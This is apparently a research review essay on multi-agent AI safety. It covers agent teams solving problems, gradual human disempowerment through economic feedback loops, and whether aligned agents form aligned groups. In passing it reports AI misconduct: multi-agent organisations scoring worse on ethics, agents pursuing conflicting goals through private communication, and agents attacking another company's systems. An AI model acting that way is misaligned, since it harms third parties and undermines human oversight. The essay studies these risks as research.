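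This case matches the hypothesis's prediction less closely than it first appears to. According to TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI credits a single internal model with the solution. The agents were apparently copies of that model with the same underlying skills, whereas each agent in the financial example has an ability the others lack.

Copies can achieve a great deal without complementary skills. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 10,000 copies succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. This works especially well in mathematics, where a computer can check which attempt succeeded. Leiphone's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？* describes the real team as doing more than guessing in parallel, with a loop of constructing, correcting and verifying.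 Dividing labor this way doesn't require complementary skills, since equally skilled colleagues also divide labor.

An experiment on smaller problems could separate these explanations. Researchers would give the same total budget to one agent working for a long time, to copies that can't communicate, to copies that can, and to a mixed team of specialists. If communicating copies did better than isolated ones, collaboration would matter; otherwise, the gain would come from repeated attempts. The results would support the patchwork idea specifically only if the specialists had an advantage.

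Tomašev and colleagues mention that agents may be copies of one base model, which they count as an advantage because copies are less likely to have conflicting goals. So they could cite the Navier–Stokes team as support. But a hypothesis that covers both copies and specialists is much less specific. Their more interesting claim was that a network of limited agents would become general before any single agent did, and the events of 2026 count against it. The cost argument may still hold for routine work, where nobody would pay for 10,000 copies of a frontier model.

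The difference matters for safety because a team of copies usually has one developer, who can test the underlying model, watch the team and stop it, while a patchwork can have thousands of owners, none responsible for the whole. However, copies share the same flaws, and a designed market is of little use inside a company whose agents don't trade. Tomašev and colleagues also intend their framework for interacting AGI-level systems, so it doesn't depend entirely on a patchwork arriving first.

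### How people could lose influence without a takeover

People can lose power even if no AI system seeks it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human labor and thought. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also just by being needed to run them. If AI can replace human labor and thought, the influence that comes from being needed disappears, and deliberate influence becomes weaker.

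In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60 percent of it for over a century. Businesses sell coffee to ordinary people because ordinary people have wages to spend. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to shoot, a worry that an AI security force would remove.

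Culture depends on people to survive, so an ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. This limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on to each other wouldn't have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, the Bing persona. Stories about Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, from a different company, would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

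The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live well but no longer decide where society is going. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

### One loop, step by step

Any one of these losses might be reversible if the other systems still worked. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the losses instead reinforce each other. A loop between the economy and the state could go like this:

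1. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because it is cheaper, and its competitors do the same or lose customers.
2. Income moves from wages to the profits of companies that use AI.
3. The state comes to rely on taxes on those profits more than on taxes on wages.
4. The companies spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising, and a government that needs their money has a reason to listen.
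5. New rules make it easier to replace more staff, which starts the loop again.

Suppose a country earns 60 in wages and 40 in profits and taxes both at 25 percent. Wages provide 15 of its 25 in revenue. AI then doubles the economy, but wages fall to 20 while profits rise to 180. Revenue doubles to 50, but wages provide only 5 of it, so the government now depends on taxes from workers for 10 percent of its revenue, down from 60 percent.

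Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the profits and giving everyone an income, would only shift the burden to the state. People would depend on the state for their income just as it stopped depending on them, so they would have to rely on its continued goodwill.

The loop's danger depends on its strength. Suppose that automating 1 percent of jobs leads, through the later steps, to automating another g percent. If g is 0.5, an initial 1 percent grows to 2 percent in total, and if g is 0.9, it grows to 10 percent. If g is 1 or more, the process continues until no jobs are left to automate. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect reinforcement but do not estimate g.

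Their best historical evidence comes from *rentier states*, which get their income from oil or similar sources and can therefore ignore their citizens. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. It also claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is wrong for at least the first two. Saudi citizens live fairly comfortably but have little political power, so their situation is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway is a more hopeful case. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norway still needs its people to work, and AI could remove that need too.

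### Would aligned AI systems raise the alarm?

Surely people would notice all this and stop it. If developers succeed in aligning individual AI systems, those systems could also warn their users and help them organize.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that noticing isn't enough when everyone who resists falls behind. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both limit automation and 2 if neither does. If only one limits it, that country gets 1 and the other gets 4. An honest AI adviser would warn each government that both countries are heading for a bad result, but would still recommend automating without limits, because that is better for its own country whatever the other does. The warning may also be hard to believe. In an economic model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt, wages rise for a while and collapse only shortly before full automation, so the early evidence would look good.

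This reply shows that warnings alone could fail, but not that coordination would. An enforceable agreement would change the two countries' choices, and AI might make such agreements easier to reach and check, as the work on programs that read each other suggests. Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. So the disagreement is largely about timing, because people need to reach agreements while governments and companies still need them enough to listen. AI systems that faithfully serve those companies may make this harder.

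### What later work adds

Research since 2025 has clarified the scenario more than it has tested it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence from 0 to 1 and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. It stresses that dependence alone isn't disempowerment, since a patient who depends on a surgeon can still choose another one. The number is only shorthand, and 0.5 could describe either a society where everyone has some influence or one where half the people have all of it.

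*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a fair point. If people had less money to spend, companies might earn less and invest less in AI, which could weaken the loop. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI-run companies might sell mainly to each other, but then the speed of the process depends on how soon those companies could do without human customers.

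Opinions also differ on where to intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to live, and recommends managing AI's integration and meeting people's needs. By Kulveit's argument, relying on the state alone to do this would only shift the burden. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is the effect of social media algorithms, for which it cites a 2014 work, so the evidence has little bearing on chatbots.

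*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies signs of disempowerment in how people use language models, and suggests how disempowerment might begin. Workers will probably compete with people who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If the people with assistants win because they are faster, and their work expresses their values less faithfully, the economy will reward less faithful work. Researchers could test this now by asking people what they wanted a piece of work to express, then comparing work they did with and without an assistant.

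### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Großmann goes furthest, concluding that alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient. Human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI, so they don't provide a fixed target. Even with a fixed target, nobody can verify a general-purpose system in every situation, and rare failures add up. A model that fails once in a million uses fails about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day.

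The most relevant claim is that "alignment does not compose", meaning that aligned systems can form a misaligned group, and an aligned group can still do harm in a society that reacts to it. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models that Anthropic had trained to follow its written principles. Multi-agent organizations achieved business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. In another study, private communication led agents with a shared objective to pursue conflicting goals. In a third, changing only the order in which agents interacted could change the group's decision.

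Großmann concedes that none of these experiments showed that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The experiments establish that good behavior doesn't carry over automatically, but not that it never can, so it is more useful to ask under which conditions it does. For example, Doshi and colleagues' rules for tool calls block a private email no matter how many well-meaning steps led to it. The verification results also concern the worst case, so they rule out a universal guarantee but not guarantees about narrower systems.

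### Roles, values and reactions

Three recent proposals aim to align something larger than a single model. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas call for *institutional alignment*. They compare training from human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and argue that this can't work for billions of agents. Human societies don't rely on everyone being virtuous. A courtroom, for example, works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. AI agents would have similar roles and check each other. A labor department's AI, for instance, might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

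The idea that it doesn't matter who fills a role conflicts with Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions serve people partly because the people in them can refuse, as when an official declines to carry out a cruel order. Evans and colleagues want humans to remain in these institutions, but they don't say which roles humans must keep. Separate roles are also less useful if the same model fills all of them, because of the shared blind spots that Kolt and colleagues worry about.

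*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) focuses on what institutions know about people's values. In one example, a user wants meaningful connection, which the app measures as daily active users, advertisers as views and the stock market as quarterly revenue. If each measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, and the errors are unrelated, quarterly revenue has a correlation of only about 0.5 with what the user wanted. Real institutions don't form such a neat chain, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, but the example shows how the original value can get lost even when every level does its job fairly well.

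They blame how AI developers represent values. Preferences and clicks don't distinguish a value from an addiction, while written principles such as "be helpful" leave too much open to interpretation. They propose "thick" models of value, which also record why something matters and how it relates to other values. In one method, a chatbot interviewed people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people began with a slogan or a Bible verse, but on reflection wanted her to have the chance to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

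That is a striking result on a divisive subject, but it doesn't address incentives. A company that knew exactly what its users valued might still earn more by keeping them scrolling. Edelman and colleagues therefore suggest intermediaries that would bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much those users' lives improved. The company would then have a reason to influence the measurement, so any good measure of flourishing would have to withstand much stronger pressure than a survey does.

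Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that cooperation should replace alignment as the central problem. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its developers treat the world as something that doesn't react to it. In their example, three booking systems learn to reserve tables they may not need, to improve their users' chances of getting one. Restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants soon have empty tables, and hundreds of people have nowhere to eat, even though every system did what its designers asked.

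Their central concept is *self-undermining* optimization, in which an agent improves on past data but gets worse in use. Suppose each extra reservation is worth 1 point on past data. Once the agent is in use, restaurants react, and n reservations are worth n − 0.1n² points in total. Ten reservations score 10 on past data and 0 in use. The best number in use is five, which scores 2.5, so any training that pushes the agent beyond five lowers its score in use. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens whenever others' reactions are harmful to the agent and strong enough. The proof nearly restates its assumptions, so the result's importance depends on how often real reactions are that strong.

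Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers can't simply predict the reactions, because past data can't show how people will respond to something new, and people also respond to the predictions. Even perfect prediction wouldn't make a decision legitimate, since people affected by it expect a chance to object. These are good reasons to test AI among people and systems that adapt, but alignment is still necessary. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, seeing what was wrong didn't require a theory of how restaurants react. Trivedi and colleagues also define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good outcomes over bad ones, which still requires someone to decide which outcomes are good.

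### What to measure

Each remedy implies a different experiment.

| Remedy | What to measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional alignment | How much decisions change when different models fill the same roles | Auditors regularly miss violations by copies of their own model |
| Full-stack alignment | How closely the targets of apps, companies and markets follow what users say they value | Targets drift just as far with thick models of value as with clicks |
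| Cooperation in place of alignment | The gap between an agent's score on past data and its score among people and agents that react | The gap stays small as agents become more capable |

The third experiment is the hardest to design. The simulated people and companies must react as real ones would, and researchers have to decide how far each side anticipates the other. Scores must also be comparable between runs, or each test will only describe one possible outcome.

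None of these experiments measures how much influence people have left. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would measure how much people delegate, but not whether they could take back what they delegated. A board that lets AI make 90 percent of its decisions but can overrule any of them may have more control than one that delegates 10 percent and no longer understands the business.

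Testing whether people can still take over would be more informative. Trivedi and colleagues warn that doctors who rely on AI may gradually lose the skill to catch its mistakes, and that measuring how well doctor and AI perform together won't reveal this loss. Each year, a hospital could ask its radiologists to read old scans, whose correct diagnoses are already known, without the AI. If they missed more tumors every year, their authority to overrule the AI would be becoming a formality, even if the hospital's overall results were still improving.
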